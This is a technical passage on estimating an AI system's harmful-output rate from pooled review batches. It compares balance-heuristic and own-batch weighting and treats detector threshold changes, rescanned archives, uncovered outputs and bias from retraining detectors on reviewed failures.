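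In the notation used here, let an output's contribution be its weight if it is a reviewed failure, and 0 otherwise. Let s_k be the average squared contribution of the outputs scanned in batch k, and μ_k their average contribution. Then

variance of the weighted total = Σ_k N_k s_k − Σ_k N_k μ_k².

The first sum is the second moment, which the table above breaks down by kind. Batch k yields N_k p(x) π_k(x) m(x) reviewed failures like x on average. Multiplying by the squared weight and adding up the batches gives

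own-batch weighting: p(x) m(x) · Σ_k N_k / π_k(x)

balance heuristic: p(x) m(x) · N² / Σ_k N_k π_k(x).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that (Σ a_k²)(Σ b_k²) is at least (Σ a_k b_k)² for any two lists of numbers. Taking a_k as the square root of N_k / π_k(x) and b_k as the square root of N_k π_k(x) gives

(Σ_k N_k / π_k(x)) · (Σ_k N_k π_k(x)) ≥ N².

Dividing by the second factor shows that own-batch weighting has at least as large a second moment for every x. The two second moments are equal only when every batch gives x the same inclusion probability, as for kinds A and D. For kind C, the second moment of own-batch weighting is about 25 times as large.

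Under own-batch weighting, every μ_k equals the true failure rate μ, so the subtracted sum is Nμ². Under the balance heuristic, the μ_k can differ from batch to batch, but Σ_k N_k μ_k still equals Nμ. Applying the inequality again shows that Σ_k N_k μ_k² is then at least Nμ². The balance heuristic therefore starts from a second moment no larger than that of own-batch weighting and subtracts at least as much. In the running example, it subtracts 26, compared with 24 for own-batch weighting.

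### When leaving out a batch helps

The theorem compares two ways of using all the data, but discarding some of it is sometimes better than either. Agarwal and colleagues give an example with two equally likely inputs and two possible actions, where the right action earns a reward of 10 and the wrong one earns 1. The new version would choose the right action 80% of the time, for an average reward of 8.2. The first old version chose it 20% of the time and the second 90%. With one logged action from each old version, the variance of the estimate is 64.27 under own-batch weighting and 12.43 under the balance heuristic. Dropping the first version's log lowers the variance to 4.27.

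The second log alone gives an estimate of 8.9 nine times out of ten, and 2 otherwise. With both logs, the balance heuristic averages two values that are each 14.5 or 0.4, depending on whether the old version chose the right action, so the estimate can be 0.4, 7.5 or 14.5. Pooling lowers the second moment from 71.51 to 58.23, but the variance rises because the term subtracted from the second moment falls further, from 67.24 to 45.80.

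Agarwal and colleagues found the same effect in larger experiments on three public datasets in which each item can have several labels. They trained the classifier behind the first log on between 2% and 20% of the training data, the one behind the second log on 30%, and the new one on 35%. The payoff was the number of correct labels, and the first log ranged from a tenth to nine times the size of the second. Dropping the first log often lowered the variance of own-batch weighting, especially when that log was small and its classifier was very different from the new one. The balance heuristic did at least as well as own-batch weighting in every case, and its advantage grew as the classifiers became more different.

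In these experiments, a typical action earns some payoff, so the squared means are large. When failures are rare, they are tiny. The balance heuristic subtracts only 26 from a second moment of 22,180 in the running example. Expressed for the failure rate instead of the total, the second moment is the sum over x of

p(x) m(x) / Σ_k N_k π_k(x).

Another batch can only increase the denominator, so pooling never raises this part of the variance. Pooling can raise the variance only by reducing the subtracted part, which for a single batch is μ² / N_k. For a batch of 100,000 outputs, that is 0.00001 times the squared failure rate, while the variance under the balance heuristic is about 0.0046 times the squared failure rate. Adding a correctly weighted batch therefore barely reduces precision, even in the worst case.

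Adding another batch under the balance heuristic usually improves precision a great deal. Batch 2 alone has a standard error of 13.1%, and adding batch 1 cuts it to 6.8%. Own-batch weighting can make precision worse. If version 1's audit had covered 0.5% of the unflagged outputs instead of 1%, adding batch 1 with own-batch weights would have raised the standard error from 13.1% to 15.8%, while balance weights would have lowered it to 7.7%.

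*Active Learning with Logged Data* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2018) overstates the advantage of the balance heuristic, which it uses to combine old labels with new ones when training a classifier. It states that the heuristic always has a lower variance than own-batch weighting and than ignoring the old data. The first comparison holds, apart from ties, but the second does not. Suppose that every outcome is 1, that each of the n examples in the first batch is labelled independently with probability 1/2, and that all n examples in the second batch are labelled. The second batch alone always gives an estimate of exactly 1, so its variance is zero. The balance heuristic gives each label a weight of 4/3, so its estimate depends on how many labels the first batch has, and its variance is 1/(9n). The work of Agarwal and colleagues, which the paper cites for its statement, also contains a counterexample,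 the rise from 4.27 to 12.43.

The statement is nearly right for failure data, though. If only a share μ of the outcomes are 1, pooling these two batches lowers the variance whenever μ is below 75%, and lowers it by a third at a failure rate of 1%.

A follow-up, *The Label Complexity of Active Learning from Observational Data* (2019), criticises the 2018 estimator for its high variance and adds a penalty on the second moment, which makes training favour classifiers whose error can be estimated more precisely. When a rule rarely selects an output, the balance heuristic removes the resulting disadvantage only if another rule selects that output more often, and no rule does so for kind D.

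### Weighting whole batches

A developer can give the worse log less weight instead of dropping it. Agarwal and colleagues keep own-batch weights within each log and weight the logs' estimates by the inverse of their variances. In their example, the first log gets about 2% of the weight, and the variance is 4.19, slightly below the 4.27 from the second log alone. They found that neither this method nor the balance heuristic is always better. In their experiments, batch-level weights did better when the classifiers differed a lot, and the balance heuristic when they were similar.

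For the running example, the ideal batch-level weights are about 29% for batch 1 and 71% for batch 2. They lower the standard error from 12.1% with own-batch weighting to 11.0%, still far above the 6.8% with the balance heuristic. A single weight for a whole batch cannot reflect that version 1 is the better source for kind B and version 2 for kind C.

The developer also has to estimate the variances. In the classifier experiments, a few hundred logged actions were enough for estimated weights to perform almost as well as ideal ones. Estimated weights are less reliable when failures are rare, because an audit that happens to find few failures produces both a low estimate and a low estimated variance. About one time in seven, batch 2's audit finds no failures. The batch's estimated variance is then so low that the batch gets about 98% of the weight, and the pooled estimate is about 0.90%. Estimated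 weights therefore favour whichever batch has missed the most failures. The developer can avoid this by basing the weights on scan totals and audit rates.

### How much room is left for better weights

Veach's theorem limits what other weights could achieve. As He and Owen state it, for n_k draws from each density and n draws in total,

variance of the balance heuristic ≤ variance of any other choice + (1 / min n_k − 1/n) μ².

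A scanned output that nobody reviewed can count as a draw with the value 0, so the scan totals N_k can replace n_k. In the running example, the last term is then 24 on the scale of the weighted total, and the variance of the balance heuristic is about 22,150. No other weights of the kind Veach considered could therefore reduce the variance by more than about 0.1%. The batch-level weights are of this kind, so for rare failures the balance heuristic can't do noticeably worse than they do.

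It also includes the method that Sbert and Elvira (2019) proposed in *Generalizing the Balance Heuristic Estimator in Multiple Importance Sampling*. They let the coefficients in the average inclusion probability differ from the scan totals and derived the conditions that the best coefficients satisfy. With the best coefficients, the variance is never higher than that of the balance heuristic and is usually lower. But the conditions depend on the outcome at every x, which the developer is trying to learn, and here the gain could not exceed the same 0.1%.

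However, one step in Veach's proof holds only if the weights are not negative, as Kondapaneni, Vévoda and colleagues pointed out in *Optimal Multiple Importance Sampling*. They derived the weights that minimise the variance without this restriction. In one of their test integrals, the balance heuristic had a variance of 1.33, and the theorem implied that no other choice could go below about 0.8. The optimal weights, some of them negative, reached 0.307. In a rendered scene, the optimal weights gave about a tenth of the error of the *power heuristic*, a variant of the balance heuristic that favours the density most likely to produce a given point.

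Negative weights work because they are equivalent to *control variates*. A control variate is a quantity whose true average is known, so its error in the sample can help correct the estimate. The developer knows from the scan log that version 1 flags 2% of all outputs. If the weighted pool implies 2.1%, it slightly overrepresents the kinds of output that version 1 flags, and the failure estimate is probably a little high. He and Owen build control variates from the sampling densities and find their coefficients by regression. With the best coefficients, the variance is never higher than that of the best single batch alone, so there is never a reason to drop data. Estimating the coefficients from the same sample adds a bias, which becomes negligible as the sample grows.

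To use this correction, the developer must know what share of all outputs each rule would select and re-score the harmless reviewed outputs as well as the failures. Kondapaneni and colleagues warn that their method, unlike the balance heuristic, must keep draws whose value is zero.

Kallus, Saito and Uehara, in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies*, settled how much any such correction could achieve. Their estimator adds a model q(x) that predicts the chance that an output is a failure. For the developer's problem, it becomes

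estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ [ q(x) + R · (y − q(x)) / π̄(x) ]

where the sum runs over all scanned outputs and π̄(x) is the average inclusion probability from the balance heuristic. The predictions cover every output, and the reviewed outputs correct them. Setting q(x) to 0 everywhere gives the balance heuristic back. With known selection rules, the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, as long as the developer never trains the model on the same outputs it is used to correct. Kallus and colleagues do this by splitting the data into parts and predicting each part with a model trained on the others.

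If q(x) approaches the true failure chance m(x) as the data grow, the estimator that uses q(x) provably has the lowest large-sample variance of any well-behaved estimator. The best weights do not depend on which batch an output came from, even when the method is free to use that information. This minimum variance is the same when the rules are unknown, but reaching it then requires good estimates of them.

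In the running example, perfect predictions would lower the standard error from 6.79% to 6.76%. They replace m(x) in the second moment with m(x)(1 − m(x)), apart from a small term for how m(x) varies across outputs. For kind D, where m(x) is 0.001, this removes a thousandth of the variance. A model that predicted 1% instead of 0.1% for every kind D output would increase kind D's part of the variance by about 8%, so a mediocre model could lose more precision than a perfect one would gain.

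| Method | Standard error | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 2 alone | 13.1% | Batch 2's inclusion probabilities and scan total |
| Own-batch weighting | 12.1% | Each failure's inclusion probability in its own batch, and the total N |
| Own-batch weighting with ideal batch-level weights | 11.0% | The same, plus the variance of each batch's estimate |
| Balance heuristic | 6.79% | Every rule's inclusion probability for each failure, and every scan total |
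| Estimator of Kallus and colleagues, with perfect predictions | 6.76% | The same, plus the failure chance of every scanned output |

Prediction helped more in experiments by Kallus and colleagues. They turned two datasets of handwritten digits into logs of right and wrong decisions, compared the estimators over 200 repetitions, and found that theirs generally did best. Choosing the model to minimise the estimated variance while accounting for the fixed size of each log reduced the error by up to 45% compared with ignoring those sizes. But they were counting right answers, and the policy they evaluated was a trained classifier that was presumably right most of the time. A model that could identify outputs with a high chance of failure among those that neither version flags would also help the developer, but it would be more useful as the next detector.

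### Where to spend the reviews

Changing which outputs experts read can reduce the error much more than refining the weights. A simulation by He and Owen estimated the probability of a rare event, about 7 in 100,000, using 109 sampling densities, many of them poorly suited to the task. Drawing equally from all of them and applying the balance heuristic reduced the variance by a factor of 65 compared with plain random sampling. Adding control variates raised that factor to 70. Using a pilot sample to decide how many draws to take from each density raised it to 1,664 without control variates and 1,677 with them.

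Llorente and Martino give the standard rule, Cochran–Neyman allocation, for dividing a fixed number of draws among sources. Each source should get draws in proportion to the standard deviation of its contribution. In batch 1, the developer divides 2,980 reviews between 2,000 flagged outputs, 30% of which are failures, and 98,000 unflagged outputs, 0.5% of which are failures. Individual flagged outputs vary more, but there are 49 times as many unflagged ones, so the rule assigns about 350 reviews to flagged outputs and 2,630 to unflagged ones, instead of 2,000 and 980. The standard error of the estimate from batch 1 alone would drop from 20% to 13%.

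The experts would then find about 117 failures instead of 605, which makes this a poor choice for a developer who also wants examples for training safeguards. Keeping all the flagged reviews and doubling both audits to 2% would require 1,950 more reviews and, with balance weights, lower the pooled standard error from 6.8% to 5.1%.

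## Moved thresholds, rescanned archives and outputs no version could catch

All the weights so far assume that the developer knows which rules could have caught an output and how many chances each rule had. Three kinds of event change these facts. If the developer moves the threshold, the flagged sets are nested, because the lower threshold flags everything the higher one does. If the developer retrains the detector, the flagged sets overlap only partly, because each version flags some outputs that the other misses. If the developer rescans an old archive, its outputs get a second chance of review, and the pool may contain some of them twice.

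### Why the records confuse them

If a log gives only a detector's name, its threshold and a count of flags, a reader can't tell these events apart. Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, is a well-documented case. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jigsaw retrained the underlying model without version numbers or a changelog. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) reports that many comments scored much lower after May 2022. A log reading "Perspective API, threshold 0.5" would show the output of what were in effect two classifiers as a single batch.

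The number of flagged texts can also mislead, because retraining a detector can lower it just as raising the threshold can. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, used Perspective API to re-score about 100,000 prompts that others had scored before September 2020. The number above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts left the flagged set, but 232 entered it, which raising a threshold can't cause. A developer therefore has to compare the flagged sets themselves to distinguish a retrained detector from a moved threshold. With Perspective API that is no longer possible for most texts, since the old versions are gone and Jigsaw is closing the service at the end of 2026.

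Rescanning old material also distorts counts. Bickert and Fishman (2018), in *Hard Questions*, reported that Facebook acted on 1.9 million pieces of content related to ISIS and al-Qaeda in the first quarter of 2018, 9.4 million in the second and 3 million in the third. Most of the second quarter's total was old material that Facebook had gone back to look for. The newly uploaded content it acted on rose from 1.2 million pieces to 2.2 million in the second quarter and stayed at about that level in the third.

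### A moved threshold

Suppose a developer scans 100,000 outputs at a high threshold and another 100,000 at a lower one, with the same detector and no audit. An output that scores above both thresholds has an inclusion probability of 1 in each batch, so its balance weight is

200,000 / (100,000 + 100,000) = 1.

An output that scores between the two thresholds has probability 0 in the first batch and 1 in the second, so its weight is

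200,000 / (0 + 100,000) = 2.

Outputs scoring between the two thresholds were flagged only in the second batch, so each one also has to represent a similar output that went unflagged in the first. Raising the threshold instead of lowering it would give the same weights, because the order of the batches doesn't matter, but unequal scan totals would change them. If the developer had scanned only 25,000 outputs at the lower threshold, the weight for outputs between the thresholds would be 125,000 / 25,000, or 5.

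Suppose version 2 of the detector from the running example starts with a threshold so high that it flags only kind A, and the developer then lowers it until it flags kinds A and C. The pool would contain 1,000 failures of kind A and 400 of kind C. Counting each failure once gives a rate of 1,400 / 200,000, or 0.7%. Counting the kind C failures twice gives 1,800 / 200,000, or 0.9%, which is the rate of failures that version 2 can flag at the lower threshold.

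When the sets are nested, the pool covers the same failures as the batch with the lowest threshold. The other batches make the estimate more precise but don't extend it to new kinds of failure.

### A retrained detector

Crossing sets can extend coverage. The next table shows the running example without the audit, so experts read only the outputs that version 1 or version 2 flags.

| Kind | Failures found in batch 1 | Failures found in batch 2 | Own-batch total | Balance weight | Balance total | True total |
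|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 100 | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| C | 0 | 400 | 400 | 2 | 800 | 800 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 192 |
| All | 600 | 900 | 1,500 | | 2,000 | 2,192 |
| Failure rate | | | 0.75% | | 1.0% | 1.096% |

Own-batch weighting gives every failure a weight of 1, because each had probability 1 in the batch that caught it. The estimate therefore misses kinds C and D in batch 1 and kinds B and D in batch 2. The balance heuristic recovers kinds B and C in full, because version 1 catches B and version 2 catches C. A developer who discarded batch 1 because version 1 was out of date would miss kind B and get an estimate of 0.9%.

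Survey statisticians arrived at the same correction through *multiple-frame surveys*, which draw separate samples from several overlapping lists, or frames. Lohr (2021), in *Multiple-frame surveys for a multiple-data-source world*, credits H. O. Hartley with the first rigorous theory, in a four-page paper of 1962. For two frames, Hartley added up the estimated total for units on the first frame only, the total for units on the second frame only, and a weighted average of the two samples' estimates for the units on both. If the flagged sets are the frames, kind B is on the first only, kind C is on the second only and kind A is on both. With equal weights in the average, the result per 100,000 outputs is

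100 + 400 + (500 + 500) / 2 = 1,000,

or 1.0%, as under the balance heuristic.

Hartley chose the weights in the average to minimise the variance, and Lohr and Rao later studied the extension to more than two frames. These weights differ from one question to the next and can be negative, as Lohr notes, so several later methods use the same weights for every question. One of them divides each unit's ordinary weight by the number of frames that contain it. Without an audit, this method also agrees with the balance heuristic, and the developer only needs to know how many versions would have flagged an output.

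### Outputs outside the coverage

Weighting cannot recover kind D here, because the pool contains no examples of it. Clémençon, Laforgue and Vogel (2022), in *Fighting Selection Bias in Statistical Learning*, make the same point about image databases that are each biased in a different way. If none of the databases could contain a certain kind of image, the pooled data cannot be used to estimate how common that kind is.

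The resulting error can be calculated. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) studies systems that learn from logs of an older version's choices, when that version could never have made some of the possible choices. It proves that inverse-probability weighting underestimates the average payoff by exactly what those missing choices contribute. For the pool, that amount is the failures outside the coverage divided by all scanned outputs, or 192 / 200,000 = 0.096 percentage points. Under own-batch weighting, the shortfall is 0.496 points in batch 1 and 0.196 in batch 2, which averages to the 0.346 points missing from the 0.75% estimate.

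The interval around 1.0% is too narrow to include 1.096%, as it also is when the audits happen to find no kind D failures. Collecting ten times as many outputs would not help, because it would only narrow the interval further.

The error can also reverse a comparison. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, one policy has an average penalty of 0.1 and another 0.7. If at least 60% of the worse policy's choices never occur in the log, training on the log may still select it, even with unlimited data, because missing penalties count as zero. Similarly, a developer who compares two AI systems without an audit may prefer the one whose failures the detectors can't catch.

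The developer can at least measure how many outputs fall outside the coverage. Without the audit, the balance weights of all reviewed outputs add up to 8,000 instead of 200,000, so 96% of the scanned outputs had no chance of review. The pool is compatible with a failure rate of 1.0%, if none of those outputs are failures, and with one of 97%, if all of them are.

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three responses to this problem. One is to exclude the choices the log can't cover. A developer taking this approach would report that 1.0% of outputs are failures that version 1 or version 2 would flag. That statement is correct and may be enough for some purposes. Lohr (2025), in *Multiple frame methods for combining data sources*, likewise advises limiting conclusions to the covered population when sampling from a complete frame would cost too much.

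Another response is to predict outcomes outside the coverage from those inside it. But kind D is so large that a small error in its predicted failure rate would noticeably change the overall estimate. Predicting 0.2% instead of 0.1% would put the overall estimate at 1.192%, as far above the true rate as 1.0% is below it. A model trained only on flagged outputs, 30% of which are failures, would have little basis for predicting kind D's rate to within 0.1 percentage points.

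One response, considering only policies that seldom make uncovered choices, worked particularly well in their experiments. This suits someone choosing a policy, but a developer who wants the failure rate of all outputs can't exclude any of them.

### What a small audit changes

An audit of any size extends coverage to every output. Suppose experts read 0.1% of the unflagged outputs instead of 1%, about 195 in total. They would have a more than 80% chance of finding no kind D failures, but even that result would be informative. Allowing for three missed failures, as before, but with a weight of 1,000 each, would add 1.5 percentage points, so the developer could put the upper limit at about 2.5% instead of 97%.

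An audit this small gives a worse single best estimate than no audit. The estimate's standard error is about 20% of the true failure rate under the balance heuristic and 38% under own-batch weighting, whereas the estimate without an audit is too low by 9%. In the running example, the audit rate has to reach about 0.5% before the balance estimate is typically closer to the truth than one that ignores kind D. But a developer without an audit can't know that the shortfall is only 9%, because it could be any size.

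The 1997 National Survey of America's Families, which Lohr describes, shows how much a small sample outside the main frame can contribute. The survey focused on low-income families and reached most of them by telephone, but about 20% of families in poverty had no telephone. Interviewers therefore visited a sample of areas and interviewed only the households without telephones, much as a random audit covers only unflagged outputs. These households made up 1,488 of the 44,461 interviewed. Including them raised the estimated share of children in households below twice the poverty threshold by about 3.6 percentage points. The difference was small for many other questions, but the statisticians could not have known that without the visits.

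To save money, the designers had left out areas where they expected few households to lack a telephone. Later data suggested that those areas had more households without telephones than expected. An audit that skips a type of traffic because the developer believes it is safe creates the same kind of gap.

### Scanning the same archive twice

In the running example, versions 1 and 2 scan different outputs. Suppose instead that version 2 scans the same 100,000 outputs as version 1, again with a 1% audit of those it doesn't flag. The developer removes duplicates so that each reviewed output appears in the pool once.

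An output is missing from this pool only if both scans missed it. If the scans select independently, the chance that all of them miss x is the product of the separate chances, so the chance that x is in the pool is

P(x) = 1 − Π_k (1 − π_k(x)).

For kinds A, B and C, at least one factor in the product is zero, so P(x) is 1 and the weight is 1. For kind D, P(x) is 1 − 0.99², or 0.0199, and the weight is 50.25. The weighted total must now be divided by the 100,000 distinct outputs, because rescanning the archive with a second detector adds no new outputs.

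| Kind | Distinct failures in the pool | Correct weight | Correct total | Weight for separate streams | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 1 | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| B | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1.98 | 198 |
| C | 400 | 1 | 400 | 1.98 | 792 |
| D | 1.91 | 50.25 | 96 | 100 | 191 |
| All | 1,001.91 | | 1,096 | | 1,681 |

The last two columns show what happens if the developer uses the balance weights for two separate streams. Kinds B, C and D count almost double, which raises the estimated failure rate to 1.68%. The weight of 1.98 would make each kind C failure also represent another that version 1 missed, but version 2 already caught that one when it rescanned the archive. Dividing by the 200,000 scans instead gives 0.84%, which is also wrong. No divisor can correct the estimate, because kind A isn't doubled and its share of the failures falls from 45.6% to 29.7%.

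The developer can also keep the duplicates and weight each record by one over the expected number of times the scans catch such an output, Σ_k π_k(x). Kind A then contributes 1,000 records with a weight of 1/2, kinds B and C contribute 101 and 404 records with a weight of 1/1.01, and kind D contributes 1.92 records with a weight of 50. The weighted counts are 500, 100, 400 and 96, which again total 1,096. The balance weights for separate streams are twice as large, so they remain correct for a rescan if the developer keeps the duplicates and divides the weighted total by 200,000.

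Both methods appeared in the survey literature in 1986. Singh and Mecatti, in *Generalized Multiplicity-Adjusted Horvitz-Thompson Estimation as a Unified Approach to Multiple Frame Surveys*, attribute the version without duplicates to Bankier and the one with duplicates to Kalton and Anderson. In their 96 simulated surveys with three frames, the average error was 23.4% for Bankier's method and 22.9% for Kalton and Anderson's. For the rescanned archive, the two methods' standard errors are also nearly equal, at 6.3% of the true rate.

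The choice therefore depends mainly on the records. To remove duplicates, the developer must identify them by an identifier for each output, not by its text. If the AI system gives the same harmful answer to fifty users, those are fifty failures, and a program that deletes repeated text would leave one. Keeping duplicates avoids the matching, but the developer must then record the experts' verdict on an output once for every scan that selected it. By reusing verdicts, the experts would read each output only once, or about 5,910 outputs instead of 6,950.

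Keeping duplicates also avoids assuming that the scans select outputs independently. Developers sometimes choose which outputs to audit by computing a number from each output's identifier and taking the lowest 1%. If both scans use the same calculation, the second audit selects the same kind D outputs as the first, and the chance of review stays at 0.01 instead of rising to 0.0199. The product formula would then give a weight of 50.25 instead of 100, and the estimate would miss half of kind D. The expected number of catches is still 0.02, so dividing by it remains correct on average, although the estimate is noisier than with independent audits.

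In practice a new detector may scan both the archive and new traffic. Suppose version 2 scans version 1's 100,000 outputs and 100,000 new ones. The developer can treat the archive as one batch with the combined rule P(x) and the new traffic as another batch with version 2's rule, then apply the balance heuristic to the two. With duplicates removed, the weights are

kinds A and C: 200,000 / (100,000 + 100,000) = 1

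kind B: 200,000 / (100,000 + 1,000) = 1.98

kind D: 200,000 / (1,990 + 1,000) = 66.9.

The weighted total is again 2,192 failures among 200,000 distinct outputs. Version 2 has scanned everything, so kind C no longer needs a higher weight. Kind B still needs one because version 1 never scanned the new traffic.

The archive may be a sample too. In *Estimation methods on multiple sampling frames in two-stage sampling designs*, Chauvet and Tandeau de Marsac examined surveys in which two samples share a first stage of selection, and showed that the methods of Hartley, Bankier, and Kalton and Anderson still apply within that first stage. If the developer had archived a random tenth of all traffic, the weights above would describe the archive, and multiplying them by ten would estimate the number of failures in all traffic. A third or fourth scan could find more failures in the archive, but none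 in the nine tenths of traffic that the developer never stored.

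## When the next detector is trained on the pool

Developers usually train a new detector on failures the old one helped find, as OpenAI's moderation team did in each round of labelling. The proof for the balance heuristic assumes that every selection rule is fixed before anyone reviews an output. If version 2's rule depends on the verdicts in batch 1, the balance heuristic is biased, usually downwards, but own-batch weighting stays correct on average.

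### An exact example

Suppose the developer scans one output in each of two rounds, and each output is a failure with probability p. Experts review the first output with probability 1/2. If they find a failure, they always review the second output. Otherwise, they review it with probability 1/2.

Both scan totals are 1, so a reviewed failure adds 1 / (π_1 + π_2) to the balance estimate. There are two cases.

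- With probability p/2, the experts find a failure in round 1. Then π_2 is 1, and each reviewed failure adds 1 / (1/2 + 1) = 2/3. The first output adds 2/3 and the second adds 2p/3 on average.
- With probability 1 − p/2, they find nothing in round 1. Then π_2 is 1/2, and a reviewed failure adds 1. The second output adds p/2 on average.

The average estimate is therefore

(p/2) · (2/3 + 2p/3) + (1 − p/2) · p/2 = 5p/6 + p²/12.

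If p is 0.1, that is 8.42% instead of 10%, or about 16% too low.

Almost all of the error comes from round 1, which should contribute p/2 on average but contributes only p/3. The earlier proof multiplied the average number of failures like x by their common weight, which is valid only if the weight is the same in every repetition. Here the weight is lower in exactly those repetitions where round 1 finds such a failure. Finding one causes the next detector to select similar cases more often, which increases the denominator of that failure's weight and so lowers the weight.

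The bias can also be upward. If the developer decides after a find that this type of failure is well understood and lowers the second review probability to 1/4, the average becomes 7p/6 − p²/12. At p = 0.1, that is about 16% too high.

Own-batch weighting gives exactly p in both versions. π_2 is known by the time the developer scans the second output, and dividing by it gives the right average whatever its value. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) prove this for any number of rounds in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*. If each term is correct on average given everything that happened before it, the mean of the terms is also correct on average, even though they are correlated. The proof requires a divisor that doesn't depend on the results, so the guarantee is lost if the developer divides by the sum of the weights instead of the scan total, or ends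 a batch as soon as it has produced enough failures.

### How large the bias is for common and rare failures

The bias is small when batch 1 contains many examples of a kind, because version 2 would then have learned to flag that kind even if any one of them had been missing. Suppose that in the running example version 2 learns to flag kind C only if batch 1's audit finds at least one kind C failure. The audit finds four on average and finds none about one time in fifty-five, so the balance total for kind C averages 793 failures instead of 800.

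Suppose, in a variation on the example, that all kind D failures share a feature, so that auditing one would teach version 2 to flag them all. The audit in batch 1 finds an average of 0.96 kind D failures and finds none 38% of the time. If it finds none, the kind D total averages 96. If it finds at least one, version 2 flags the rest, each of these failures has a weight of 1.98, and the total averages about 193. The overall average is 156, which is 19% below the correct 192.

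With fixed rules, high totals from lucky audits, where a single audited failure has a weight of 100, would offset the low totals from unlucky ones. Here the lucky audits cause the detector to be retrained, which removes the weight of 100 that would have offset the low totals. The estimated failure rate falls only from 1.096% to 1.078%, but a developer deciding which rare failures to work on would underestimate kind D by almost a fifth.

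### Scores on a detector's own training data

Re-scoring adds a second error, which more data may not remove. A classifier may score a failure from its training data higher than a new failure of the same kind. The balance heuristic requires the probability that version 2 would have flagged such an output in new traffic. Re-scoring the training data then overstates that probability, so the weight is too small.

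In the running example, this affects version 2's scores on the 2,980 outputs of batch 1. Version 1's scores on batch 2 are not affected, because those outputs did not exist when the developer trained version 1. As an extreme case, suppose version 2 has memorised every failure in batch 1 and scores them all above its threshold, but still doesn't flag new outputs of kinds B and D.

| Kind | Correct balance total | Total with memorised scores |
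|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 200 | 102 |
| C | 800 | 800 |
| D | 192 | 98 |
| All | 2,192 | 2,000 |
| Failure rate | 1.096% | 1.0% |

The 100 kind B failures from batch 1 now weigh 1 instead of 1.98, because version 2 appears certain to catch them. A kind D failure from the first audit weighs 1.98 instead of 100. The result is the same 1.0% that the developer would have got without an audit, even though the audit found what it should have.

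One way to check for this problem is to keep some of batch 1's reviewed failures out of the training data, then compare the share of them that version 2 flags with the share it flags among the failures it trained on. In this extreme case, version 2 would flag all the failures it had trained on but only about 83% of those held back. Adding up the weights of all reviewed outputs would not reveal the problem. If version 2 has also memorised the harmless outputs, it scores those of kinds A and C too low, which makes their weights too large. But the sum would rise only from 200,000 to about 201,900, and chance in the audits alone moves it by about 4,400.

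A detector built by prompting a language model can have the same problem without any training if the developer pastes past failures into the prompt as examples.

### Adaptive multiple importance sampling

Researchers who run simulations met this problem when they began adapting their sampling densities to earlier draws. In *Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling*, Cornuet, Marin and colleagues (2009) applied the weights of Veach and Guibas to densities chosen one after another. Their algorithm draws a sample, weights it, and fits the next density to all the weighted draws so far. After each new sample, it recomputes the weight of every draw with the latest density included in the mixture.

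Cornuet and colleagues point out that this makes the estimate biased, because the weight of an early draw depends on later densities, which depend on that draw. They could not work out how the bias changes as rounds accumulate, so they could not prove that the estimate converges to the right answer.

They tested the mixture weights on a banana-shaped distribution in 5, 10 and 20 dimensions, starting with 100,000 draws and adding ten rounds of 10,000. For comparison, they ran the same adaptive scheme with each draw weighted by its own density only. Despite the bias, the mixture weights gave a smaller mean squared error over ten runs in all 18 comparisons, though ten runs are few and several of the gaps were small relative to the variation between runs.

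They also warn that the algorithm recovers badly from a poor first sample, because it adapts only to regions it has already visited. They recommend using a large part of the computing effort at the start. Training on a pool of failures has the same weakness. If the pool contains no kind D failures, version 2 sees no examples of them in training, and only an audit is likely to supply any.

Marin, Pudlo and Sedki (2014), in *Consistency of the Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling*, proved convergence for a modified version of the algorithm that fits each new density only to the latest sample, using that sample's own weights. The samples grow from round to round, and the algorithm computes the mixture weights once, at the end. Because the own-sample weights are unbiased given the past, errors from earlier rounds don't build up in the fitting. As the densities settle towards a single best one,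 the mixture in the denominator settles too, and a single draw eventually has almost no influence on its own weight.

Marin and colleagues' strongest result requires the sum of 1/N_t over all rounds to be finite, where N_t is the size of sample t. Samples that grow by 10% each round meet this condition, but samples that stay the same size or grow by a fixed amount don't. Their own experiment, on a problem from population genetics, used samples that grew by a fixed amount, with 45 rounds of 100, 200, 300 draws and so on. Over 100 repetitions, the modified algorithm came closer to the target than both the original and a version with own-sample weights, by three measures of distance. They suggest that the original did worse partly because its bias accumulated during learning.

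This result offers developers limited reassurance, because convergence over many rounds of increasing size does not bound the error after two or three batches. In the two-round example, the modified algorithm would still average 8.42%, because it can learn only from round 1 and the final weights are the same as before. The proof also requires the densities to stabilize, but developers keep replacing detectors as models and policies change.

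### Learning from a log and from new labels

Yan and colleagues faced the same difficulty when combining old labels with new ones to train a classifier. They start from a log in which each example had a known chance of being labelled, then choose which examples in a new stream to send to an annotator. Their algorithm keeps a set of classifiers, any of which might still be the best, and sends an example to the annotator only if those classifiers disagree on it. It also skips examples that the log already represents well. Which examples it skips depends on where the remaining classifiers disagree, which in turn depends on earlier labels.

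Yan and colleagues regard the convergence of adaptive weights as an open problem and avoid it by using fresh data in every round. They divide both the log and the new stream into separate segments, and each round estimates errors only from its own segment. Earlier segments determine each round's rule before the round begins, so the usual proof applies. The new stream's segments double in size, so the algorithm fits the final classifier to about half of the new stream and a third of the log. They leave using all the data to future work.

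Yan and colleagues ran their experiments on one synthetic dataset and 11 public ones. They held back 20% of each dataset for testing and divided the rest equally between the log and the new stream. Four artificial policies decided which labels in the log were visible. The first revealed each label with probability 0.005. The second split the examples into three groups and revealed their labels with probabilities of 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5. The third favoured examples on which a rough classifier had low confidence, and the fourth favoured those on which it had high confidence. They repeated each experiment ten times and measured the area under the curve of test error against labels requested, so lower is better.

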